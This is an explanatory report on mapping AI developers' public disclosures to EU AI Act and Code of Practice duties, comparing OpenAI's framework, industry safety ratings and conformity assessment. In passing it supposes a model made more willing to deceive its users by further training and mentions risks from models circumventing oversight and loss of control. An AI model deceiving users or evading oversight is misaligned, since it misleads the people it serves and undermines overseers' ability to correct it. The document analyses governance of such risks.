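A system card describes a model at release, while the Act's duties cover a much longer period. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities. Anything the same company later develops from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, though they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

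The table follows an invented model with systemic risk, whose developer has signed the Code.

| Date in 2027 | Event | What the public sees | What the EU rules call for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer estimates that training will take 4 × 10^25 operations | Nothing | Notify the Commission by 18 January, and confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying |
| 1 February | The pre-training run begins | Nothing | Start assessing and mitigating systemic risk |
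| 3 May | Staff start using an early version | Nothing | Decide whether the risk from this use is acceptable |
| 1 July | First release | A system card | Give the AI Office a Model Report |
| 1 October | Release of a version with powerful new tools | A second system card | Finish a new risk assessment and update the Model Report before release |

The developer has published two system cards for what the guidelines treat as one model. Anyone who maps them to the Act as two models will count the same duties twice. Both cards may also omit the months before July. The unit of reporting is different in California, where large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model or substantially updated version, according to METR.

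A crosswalk should have separate columns for the pre-training run, the version and the stage (development, internal use or release). Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model, and Anthropic's card for them makes the first two columns easy to fill in. If a company doesn't disclose which versions share a run, the entry for the run should be "lineage unknown".

A model's lineage can also affect its deadline. Under the guidelines, the August 2027 deadline for older models covers each model's whole lifecycle, so a version released in 2026 could also have until then if it came from an older model's pre-training run.

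A company that tested only the released version of its model would leave out some of the versions that usually count as the "model" under the Code. In the Code's glossary, the term usually means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

#### Internal use

The exemption for models in research and testing has limits. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that decides which EU customers' accounts to suspend would probably count as placed on the market, while one that only helps staff design experiments might not.

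Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house. The article's main example is the internal research model involved in OpenAI's July incident. Its status could also depend on its lineage. If OpenAI developed it from the same pre-training run as a model already on the EU market, the guidelines would treat the two as one model.

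The Code counts a signatory's own use of a model as "use", so a company must decide whether the risks are acceptable before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models deployed externally and only "in some cases internally", for risks that come from circumventing oversight. A single grade for this duty would give OpenAI credit for internal use based on its promise about releases, which a crosswalk can avoid by grading the two in separate rows.

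#### Models that another company modifies

Under the guidelines, a customer that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A customer that does not know the original model's training compute, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk.

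Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and a customer fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24. That is about 8% of the original amount, well below the one-third threshold, so the customer does not become a provider. But if the customer cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and the same fine-tuning exceeds it. A customer planning a large modification of a model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose system card omits the figure, therefore has good reason to ask for it.

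Few modifications are currently large enough to meet the test. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data under Article 53. If the original model carries systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. It can't use the original developer's system card to show that it has met them, because the Commission assumes in its guidelines that the developer could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

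The crosswalk should name the provider of each version and record whose tests each match relies on. It is harder to identify the provider when a model is fine-tuned through a developer's API, because the developer may still control the weights. Under the guidelines, that control may be important in deciding who made the modification. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has also published answers to questions about modified models, which are worth checking before assigning the rows.

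### Release-day evidence and continuing duties

Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously, but a release report gives results from one point in time. A crosswalk table can therefore still show a full match long after the evidence has stopped supporting it.

The Code deals with this through updates to the Model Report. Under Measure 7.6, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code gives five examples:

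- One of the conditions that the company said would undermine its case has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will.
- People are using the model, or building it into systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Other developments, such as much better evaluation methods, suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

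The last three can apply even if the company has not changed the model. If a deliberate change requires an update, the company must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. It must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it.

A signatory must also provide an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. METR reads the Code as calling for outside evaluations of these models at the same interval. If OpenAI submitted its Model Report for Astra on the release date, 3 September 2026, an update would be due by 3 March 2027. The six-monthly duty would end if GPT-6.2 displaced Astra from among OpenAI's most capable models, but the five triggers would still apply.

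There are three exceptions to the six-monthly update. OpenAI's version of the rule looks similar but is looser in several places.

| Point | Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Provide an updated report | "Determine whether to update" the report |
| Exception: no change | Capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
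| Exception: newer model | A more capable model will reach the market in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month |
| Exception: safe by comparison | Similarly safe or safer for each identified systemic risk | Similarly safe or safer, under the Code's test |
| Trigger: incidents | A serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one | A serious incident |

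If further training made a model more willing to deceive its users but no more capable, OpenAI's exception would apply but the Code's first exception would not. But OpenAI also promises an update if the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, which might cover this case, so the row for Measure 7.6 is a partial match.

Each row based on test results needs the date of the evidence and a date for the next check. When the check date passes or a trigger occurs, the mapper should mark the row "recheck" rather than "unmatched", because the tests did take place. A revised system card is not enough to clear the mark. For example, OpenAI's corrections to Astra's health scores do not show that the company updated the Model Report.

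Article 53 also requires providers to keep the technical documentation current. The law firm Kennedys notes that signatories must update the Model Documentation Form after relevant changes and keep the earlier versions. A customer can therefore ask which version of the form applies to the model it uses.

### Public summaries and confidential filings

The AI Office receives fuller documents than the public, and the Code has different rules for what a company may leave out of each.

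| Document | Recipient | What the company may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | AI Office | Nothing |
| Model Report | AI Office | Only what national security laws require it to redact |
| Serious incident report | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | What other EU law requires it to redact |
| Summary of the framework | The public, where necessary | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
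| Summary of the Model Report | The public, where necessary | The same, but it must outline the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards |

"Where necessary" means that publication would help to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it would. The company does not have to publish a summary of a Model Report if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, or a summary of its framework if all its models meet that test. An outsider who finds no summary therefore cannot tell whether an exception applies, the company judged publication unnecessary, or the company broke its commitment.

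Some evidence may not exist as a single document. Signatories must track their key decisions on systemic risk and their reasons for choosing particular methods, but they may wait until the AI Office asks before compiling this information. An employee building the crosswalk may therefore need to search meeting records and emails before concluding that a row is blank.

The AI Office may also lack information that providers have not made public. Mätzler reports that the Office's first formal requests in August included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

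OpenAI's terminology makes it harder to tell which text is public. OpenAI says in its framework that California's law calls its Model Reports "Transparency Reports", although only the California reports have to be public. It is unclear from the framework whether OpenAI writes one text and publishes a shorter version or writes two separate texts, so a mapper should not treat the public report as a copy of the one the AI Office receives.

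One column should describe the published text, and another should show who is entitled to the full version and whether anyone has confirmed receiving it. A typical entry would be "not public; AI Office entitled to it; receipt unconfirmed". A customer can then see whom to ask, and the entry doesn't imply that OpenAI has met or missed the duty.

Companies that have not signed the Code may produce a crosswalk that outsiders never see. The Commission's guidelines suggest that these companies explain their compliance to the AI Office through a gap analysis, which compares their measures with those in the Code. The guidelines also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

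### Wording that leaves the company a choice

OpenAI's framework states that its risk assessment process "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". This would still be true if OpenAI assessed a model only once, just before release, so the statement falls short of the duty to assess risk continuously. The wording is close enough to that duty that a mapper searching for the word "lifecycle" could easily grade it as a match.

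The mapper can grade such a passage by asking whether the company could do nothing and still comply with it. If so, the passage only mentions the subject. If the company must act but can choose how, the passage is a commitment, though it may be too vague to cover the whole duty.

| OpenAI's wording | What OpenAI can choose | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" | Whether to assess at a given stage | Mentions |
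| It will update its Model Report "as appropriate" | How to update it, and perhaps whether to | Mentions, on a cautious reading |
| It "implements appropriate safety mitigations" | Which mitigations to use | Commits |
| It will assess its framework "at least once every 12 months" | When to do so within each period | Commits |

OpenAI could fairly reply that the Code is full of similar words. Signatories must develop "appropriate" risk scenarios, define "appropriate" risk tiers and put "appropriate" safeguards in place. There is a good reason for this, since finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", as the Code's recitals put it. A fixed list of tests from July 2025 might have kept companies running evaluations that had become too easy for newer models. The Commission's guidelines also say that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may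 be inconsistent at first. This partly supports OpenAI's caution about promising to use outside experts.

But the Code limits this flexibility. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and its recitals add that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. The glossary also says that a list after "including" is a minimum. A signatory that relies on a particular method must be able to justify its choice to the AI Office. OpenAI's public document does not define "appropriate", so a customer has no similar standard for judging the company's choices.

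The Code's defined terms still leave room for disagreement. In its report on Commitment 8, the European Commission had to consider proportionality as well as what the words meant.

The crosswalk should quote the verb and any qualifier exactly. The summary "OpenAI assesses risk throughout the lifecycle", for example, presents something the company might do as a commitment. A short note should also record whether the company can choose whether, how or when to act. If the Code's own wording is flexible, the row should name the standard that limits the choice, so that readers don't assume two provisions fully match because both say "appropriate".

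### Changes to either text

Companies can revise their frameworks at any time and do not always announce the changes promptly. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to publish the changelog for a material update, so a changed text could be online for a month before OpenAI explains it. OpenAI might never publicly explain a change it considers immaterial. Comparing the hashes of the live file and the saved copy each month would reveal both kinds of change.

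METR's example framework shows how a revision can change a crosswalk row. Its developer is imaginary, but the revision is real, and both versions are dated. The row below covers the part of Measure 2.1 that requires a company to list possible systemic risks, using the Code's five types of risk and its examples.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the text | 13 August 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
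| Passage | Reviews "risks to" health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, with examples such as concentration of power | Reviews "risks of significant harm to" the same five subjects, with no examples |
| Grade | Partial | Partial |
| Reason | All five types, but only some of the Code's examples | All five types, but none of the examples, and only significant harm |
| Status | Replaced on 18 November 2025 | Replaces the August entry |

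The grade and the coverage figure stay the same even though the match has become weaker. The new wording may be defensible, since the Act refers to a "significant impact" on the EU market, but a mapper should add a new dated entry and keep the old one so that readers can see the change. METR's revision also added sections on a changelog and on reports about the risks of internal use, so the mapper would need to search the new text for matches to rows that were previously blank.

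Legal texts also change, and not always at the same time. The Commission's guidelines still describe its power to give a code general validity, which the July 2026 amendments removed, so a row on that power that cites only the guidelines would now be wrong. The Commission plans to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, and may amend or withdraw them. It can also adjust the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, which would affect which models need the Article 55 rows. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

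A row can also become outdated when no text has changed. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duty to mark AI-generated content applies from 2 December 2026. A crosswalk completed that November would list the duty as "not yet in force", and the entry would be wrong within weeks.

Dates from secondary sources need checking against the originals. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The official page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025. Someone building a crosswalk who trusted either later date might look for a new edition or assume the guidelines already reflected the latest amendments.

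Paragraph numbers can be wrong even in an official text. The July 2025 guidelines refer several times to paragraph 60 for the one-third threshold for modified models, but the threshold is in paragraph 63. Quoting the rule beside its number in a crosswalk row lets readers identify it despite such errors or later renumbering.

Each new entry should state whether the row changed because the company revised its document, the law changed, a deadline passed or the mapper corrected a mistake. Otherwise, a reader who sees a grade fall from full to partial may wrongly blame the company.

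## How much of the duties existing disclosures cover

Each of OpenAI's documents on its own covered between 35% and 63% of the requirements it was compared with. Several groups have scored many companies, but the largest studies assess them against good risk management or general transparency instead of the Act. Their scores therefore don't measure how much of the Act the companies' disclosures cover, though they help to show whether OpenAI's gaps are typical.

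### SaferAI's study of twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve companies that published a safety framework after the AI Seoul Summit. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, adapted its 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They call the criteria an aspirational benchmark.

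Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One criterion is whether the company has defined, at least in words, the most harm it will accept from each kind of risk. Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50% because it gives a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

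The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally.

| Dimension | What a framework should describe | Highest score | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company finds known and unknown risks and models how they could cause harm | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and the thresholds that trigger safeguards | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
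| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards, and checks that they keep working | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges and audits the decisions, and what the company reports | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

OpenAI came a close second overall with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

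The peer ceiling is the score of a hypothetical company that adopts the group's best practice on every criterion. Such a company would repeat its evaluations on Anthropic's schedule (100%), draw out a model's full capabilities with OpenAI's methods (90%) and have a risk committee like G42's (90%). It would score 54% overall, three times the median.

Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could improve a great deal by adopting existing practices. The gap between median and ceiling is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow committees and audits from other industries, while methods for measuring frontier model risk are still developing. But the ceiling is also low, and on several criteria no company scored above 10%, so there was no good practice to copy.

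#### The weakest items

The table pairs some of the lowest results with the closest provision of the Code. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the Code but suggest a full mapping as future work, so the last column is approximate.

| Item | Result | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| A process for finding new kinds of risk | No company above 10% | Measures 2.1 and 3.2 |
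| An accepted level of risk that combines probability and severity | No company above 10% | Measures 3.4 and 4.1 |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks | No company above 10% | Measure 5.1 |
| Evidence that measures against loss of control are good enough | 11 of 12 at 10% or below | Measure 5.1 |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All at 0% | Measure 7.4 |
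| Internal audit of AI risk management | 7 of 12 at 0% | Measure 8.1 |
| An executive risk officer | 8 of 12 at 0% | Measure 8.1 |

A low score here does not always mean a gap under the Code. OpenAI's cyber tiers received a full match in the crosswalk, although they contain no probabilities. A signatory could also give the AI Office its independent evaluators' reports, as Measure 7.4 requires, without promising the evaluators any freedom to publish.

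#### Commitments and conduct

The study scores what companies have written, so a company gets no credit for precautions it hasn't documented and can score well on commitments it ignores. xAI's framework commits the company to share evaluation results, for example, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria also don't measure the quality of a commitment, so a company that sets a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model can earn the same score as one that sets a sensible threshold.

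Scores under this method depend heavily on wording. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will", which is partly why Google DeepMind came just below Meta. But AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two colleagues then reviewed all the results. This is a weaker check than having two people grade independently, because the reviewers started from an existing score. But Stelling and colleagues published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so anyone can dispute any particular score.

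Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it covers 34% of its duties. A framework that scored 25% on each of the 65 criteria would score 25% overall, but the coverage formula would count every criterion as a partial match and give 50%.

### The Future of Life Institute's tables and index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has published tables that are closer to a crosswalk. They compare eight companies' policies with the Code and are part of the winter edition of the institute's AI Safety Index, which Cumming (2025) announced on 2 December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

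The audit row, a short example, covers the person who gives the board assurance under Measure 8.1, such as a head of internal audit. The institute does not grade its rows, so the grades in the last column are ones a mapper might give.

| Company | The institute's summary, shortened | Possible grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Audits of the security programme, with findings shared with management | Partial at most |
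| OpenAI | Independent audits of security controls for highly capable models | Partial at most |
| Google DeepMind | Auditing appears as an example of a safeguard | Unmatched |
| Meta and xAI | No mention of internal or external audit | Unmatched |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | No published safety framework | No document to grade |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's audits cover security, which is only one part of managing systemic risk, and neither summary names anyone who reports to the board. Someone applying the crosswalk strictly would leave both rows unmatched.

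The audit row also omits a commitment Anthropic had made to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it follows its own procedures. The institute lists this under transparency instead. Stelling and colleagues, who read the same version of Anthropic's policy, counted the review as external audit and scored the company 75% in that category, compared with 25% for internal audit.

#### The summer 2026 edition

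The Future of Life Institute published the newest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Its tables now include the three US state laws as well as the Code.

Seven outside experts graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. They received the legal provisions only as background, and the institute states that these are not an official rubric. A good grade therefore does not mean the experts found that a company complies with the Code.

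For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. xAI received a D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. Overall scores ranged from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, with an A+ worth 4.3. The institute gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in one place and C+ in another, so OpenAI's numerical score of 2.28 is safer to cite.

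Mistral's F is reasonable because the experts had no published framework to assess, but it does not necessarily mean that the company is breaching the Code, which it has signed in full. The safety chapter may not apply to Mistral's models, and if it does, the company may have sent its framework only to the AI Office. A crosswalk should therefore mark Mistral's entry "not public".

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

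SaferAI's study mostly leaves out system cards and training summaries. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) covers a wider range of disclosures about 13 companies' main models. It uses 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

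The average was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. It fell after 2024 partly because the researchers revised the indicators, added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and gathered the information themselves for six companies that submitted no report. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

#### Indicators that match Article 53

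Many of the indicators cover the same topics as Article 53. Wan and colleagues write that the first edition, from 2023, contributed to the Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models.

| Article 53 item | Matching indicators | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Training compute, time and energy | Compute usage, development duration and energy usage for the final training run | The Act requires these only for the authorities |
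| (a) and (b) Architecture and size | Basic and deeper model properties | The Act requires these for authorities and customers |
| (a) and (b) Licence and acceptable use | Terms of use; permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | The index also has indicators on how the company enforces its policy |
| (c) Copyright policy | Crawling | The indicator covers only the crawler's name and how websites can opt out |
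| (d) Training summary | Public datasets; licensed, synthetic and usage data | The index looks for the five largest sources of each kind |

Other indicators, such as water use, the cost of building the model and the company's organisation chart, have no counterpart in Article 53.

Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models. A company can score zero on compute and energy in the index and still comply fully. A zero for training data is more worrying because companies must publish the training summary, though the August 2027 deadline for older models may apply.

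The index can be stricter or more lenient than the Act. In the AI Office's template, a company can simply answer yes or no on whether it has commercial licences with rights holders, but that answer would not satisfy the index's indicator on the five largest licensed sources. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra would probably satisfy the indicator on crawling, even though the summary contains nothing equivalent to the template's list of crawled domains.

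Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies. Most of the gap came from information about distribution and use, such as usage policies, so the gap is poor evidence that signing leads a company to reveal more about its training data. Effort also affects the scores, since companies that wrote their own transparency reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher.

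### Scoring against the Act itself

Researchers at Stanford University scored model providers against a draft of the AI Act in 2023. The requirements changed before the EU adopted the law, so those scores are now only of historical interest.

The AI Accountability Lab's grades for training summaries are more useful for current law, because the lab judges documents that Article 53(1)(d) requires. But the grades cover only one of the eight duties in Articles 53 and 55.

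*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) tests the models directly for the Code's four specified risks. Such independent results could help a mapper check a company's claims, or supply evidence where a system card has none, as with harmful manipulation in Astra's card. They would not fill the company's row for Article 55(1)(a), because the Act requires the provider itself to evaluate its model.

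### Why the rankings differ

| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Risk management in high-risk industries | Experts' standards for safe development | General transparency |
| Material | One safety framework per company | Public evidence and survey answers | Public information and companies' own reports |
| Sample | 12 companies | 9 companies | 13 companies |
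| Highest | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, 2.66 of 4.3 | IBM, 95 of 100 |
| Lowest | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, 0.33 of 4.3 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 of 100 |

Meta came fourth in both SaferAI's study and the summer index, but last in the transparency index among the six companies scored in all three of its editions. These results are compatible because a company can describe its threat scenarios in detail and still say little about its data. Similarly, xAI matched Google DeepMind on risk identification in SaferAI's study, partly because it published the critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, but it shared last place for transparency.

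IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the transparency researchers' list. That score does not indicate how IBM would score on systemic risk, because neither of the other two samples includes IBM.

The three studies' criteria can't replace the Act's requirements. A safety framework could score well with SaferAI without mentioning the AI Office, although several of the Code's requirements specify what a company must send the Office and when. The studies are more useful as starting points. SaferAI's published reasoning is a good one for the rows on acceptable risk and responsibility, and the transparency index is a good one for the rows on Annexes XI and XII.

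### Where the studies agree

All three found little independent scrutiny. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders assess a model before release, and that companies often publish too little detail for anyone to reproduce their evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's experts concluded that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, partly because developers often pay the testers. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, and it reported finishing those tests only after its own staff had used the model broadly for a period. This disclosure belongs in the notes for Measure 4.2, which also covers internal use.

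Thresholds are a shared weakness of the safety frameworks. In SaferAI's study, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's experts also criticized newer frameworks because readers often cannot tell what test result would lead to stronger safeguards.

Companies disclose more about testing than about what went into a model. Wan and colleagues found this across the industry, and the crosswalk of Astra's system card shows the same pattern for one model. OpenAI's gaps on compute, energy and data are therefore typical. Even published scores can be hard to interpret, because none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has already seen the questions may score higher than it should.

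### How later documents change the picture

Many of the scores apply to documents that companies have since replaced. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. They chose it over the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published that December, because they considered it more comprehensive. By the summer 2026 index, Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.2, and Google DeepMind and Meta had also published new frameworks.

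The changes go in both directions. According to the institute's winter table, Anthropic considered harmful manipulation "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. The summer table lists two tiers for it in the compliance framework, though Anthropic calls its approach exploratory. Anthropic's row for that risk under Measure 4.1 would therefore change from unmatched to at least partially matched.

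Commitments to pause development have weakened. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50% for its policy on halting development, partly because it promised to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has since replaced its unilateral commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have loosened similar commitments. Anthropic would probably score lower on this criterion now, and each company's match with Measure 4.2 needs to be reassessed.

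Even the summer index is incomplete. In its tables on risk thresholds and safeguards, the institute assesses OpenAI by the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so anyone preparing a crosswalk should check the new ratings before citing the earlier percentages.

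The index's evidence ends two months before the AI Office gained the power to fine model providers in August 2026, so it cannot show whether enforcement has changed what companies publish. The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both from September, are among the first documents that could show this.

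## What a completed crosswalk can prove, and how conformity assessment differs

A crosswalk of public documents can prove that a company had published a specific passage by a given date. If two careful readers agree on the grade, the crosswalk is also good evidence that the passage addresses the duty it is matched with. Where the passage reports finished work, as OpenAI's test results for GPT-6 Astra do, it gives the company's own account of that work. None of this proves that the tests were good enough or that the company has met the duty.

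Conformity assessment is the Act's procedure for showing that a product meets its requirements, and it applies only to high-risk AI systems. The provider must complete it before sale and then sign a declaration that the system complies.

### Conformity assessment step by step

The provider first has to make the system meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

| Article | Requirement, in short |
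|---|---|
| 9 | A process, repeated throughout the system's life, for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, with checks for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation, written before sale |
| 12 | Automatic logs of events while the system runs |
| 13 | Instructions that allow customers to interpret the output and use it properly |
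| 14 | A design that lets a person oversee the system and override or stop it |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and staff accountability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the July 2026 amendments, lets small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" scale this system to their size, but they must still keep the level of protection the Act requires.

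The technical documentation, which comes next, has to show that the system meets the requirements. Annex IV lists its minimum contents under nine headings, from a general description to a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form from the Commission. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market.

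Article 43 then determines who carries out the assessment:

- **Most sensitive uses in Annex III, including recruitment:** the provider does it alone, under a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management system against Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the monitoring plan match what the documentation describes.
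- **Biometric systems in Annex III:** the provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.
- **Products under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices:** the provider follows the procedure in the product law, which often involves a notified body.

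Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer of a high-risk product can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. Those standards do not exist yet, but the rules for these products do not start until August 2028.

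Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system and the provider, states that the system complies with the Act, and lists any harmonised standards and notified body involved. By signing, the provider takes responsibility for compliance. The provider then adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software, and, for most Annex III systems, registers the system in an EU database. A system that is later substantially modified needs a new assessment.

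The provider of a recruitment tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body, so the assessor may be no more independent than an employee filling in a crosswalk. The main difference is that the provider must cover every requirement for one identified product and make a formal statement for which authorities can hold it liable. Someone building a crosswalk can record a partial match and move on, but a provider that finds a requirement only partly met must fix the system before signing.

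### Three ways to show compliance for a model

General-purpose AI models have no conformity assessment, declaration, CE marking or notified body. A provider that has signed the Code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a Model Report, but it doesn't need the office's approval before release. If a supplier offers an "AI Act conformity certificate" for a model, a customer should ask which article of the Act provides for one. A CE marking on a product built with the model applies only to the product.

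Articles 53(4) and 55(2) instead give model providers three ways to show that they meet their duties.

| Route | Legal effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Code of Practice | The provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but gets no presumption | Available |
| Follow a harmonised standard | Authorities must presume compliance with the duties that the standard covers | No standard exists for models |
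| Show other adequate means | The provider explains its own approach, and the Commission assesses it | Available |

The Code has some legal value even without a presumption. Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when setting a fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has also promised signatories "increased trust". He suggests that this could encourage others to sign if the AI Office visibly treats signatories differently from non-signatories.

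#### Why only a standard gives the presumption

Article 40(1) of the Act grants a presumption of conformity to systems and models that conform to a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, "to the extent that those standards cover" the relevant requirements (European Union, 2024). The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to authorities, who then have to disprove conformity. No article gives the Code the same effect.

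The Commission formally requests a harmonised standard, European standards organisations draft it, and national standards bodies vote on it. The draft includes an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the law, which independent consultants check for the Commission. That annex is a crosswalk, but it gains legal significance only when the Commission cites the standard. A company's own table, however accurate, has been through none of these steps.

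If a harmonised standard on model security existed and a provider followed it in full, the AI Office would have to produce evidence to show that the model was still insecure. A provider that follows the Code's security measures has a strong argument, because the Commission has found the Code adequate, but it must still convince the AI Office that it carried them out properly.

In practice, the difference may be smaller than it sounds. The AI Office would find it awkward to penalise a company for doing exactly what the Code describes. The harder disputes will probably be over what the Code describes, because many of its measures call for "appropriate" steps. Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published", so the Code may eventually lose its present role.

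### The state of the European standards

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for high-risk systems through a joint committee, JTC 21. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of August 2025.

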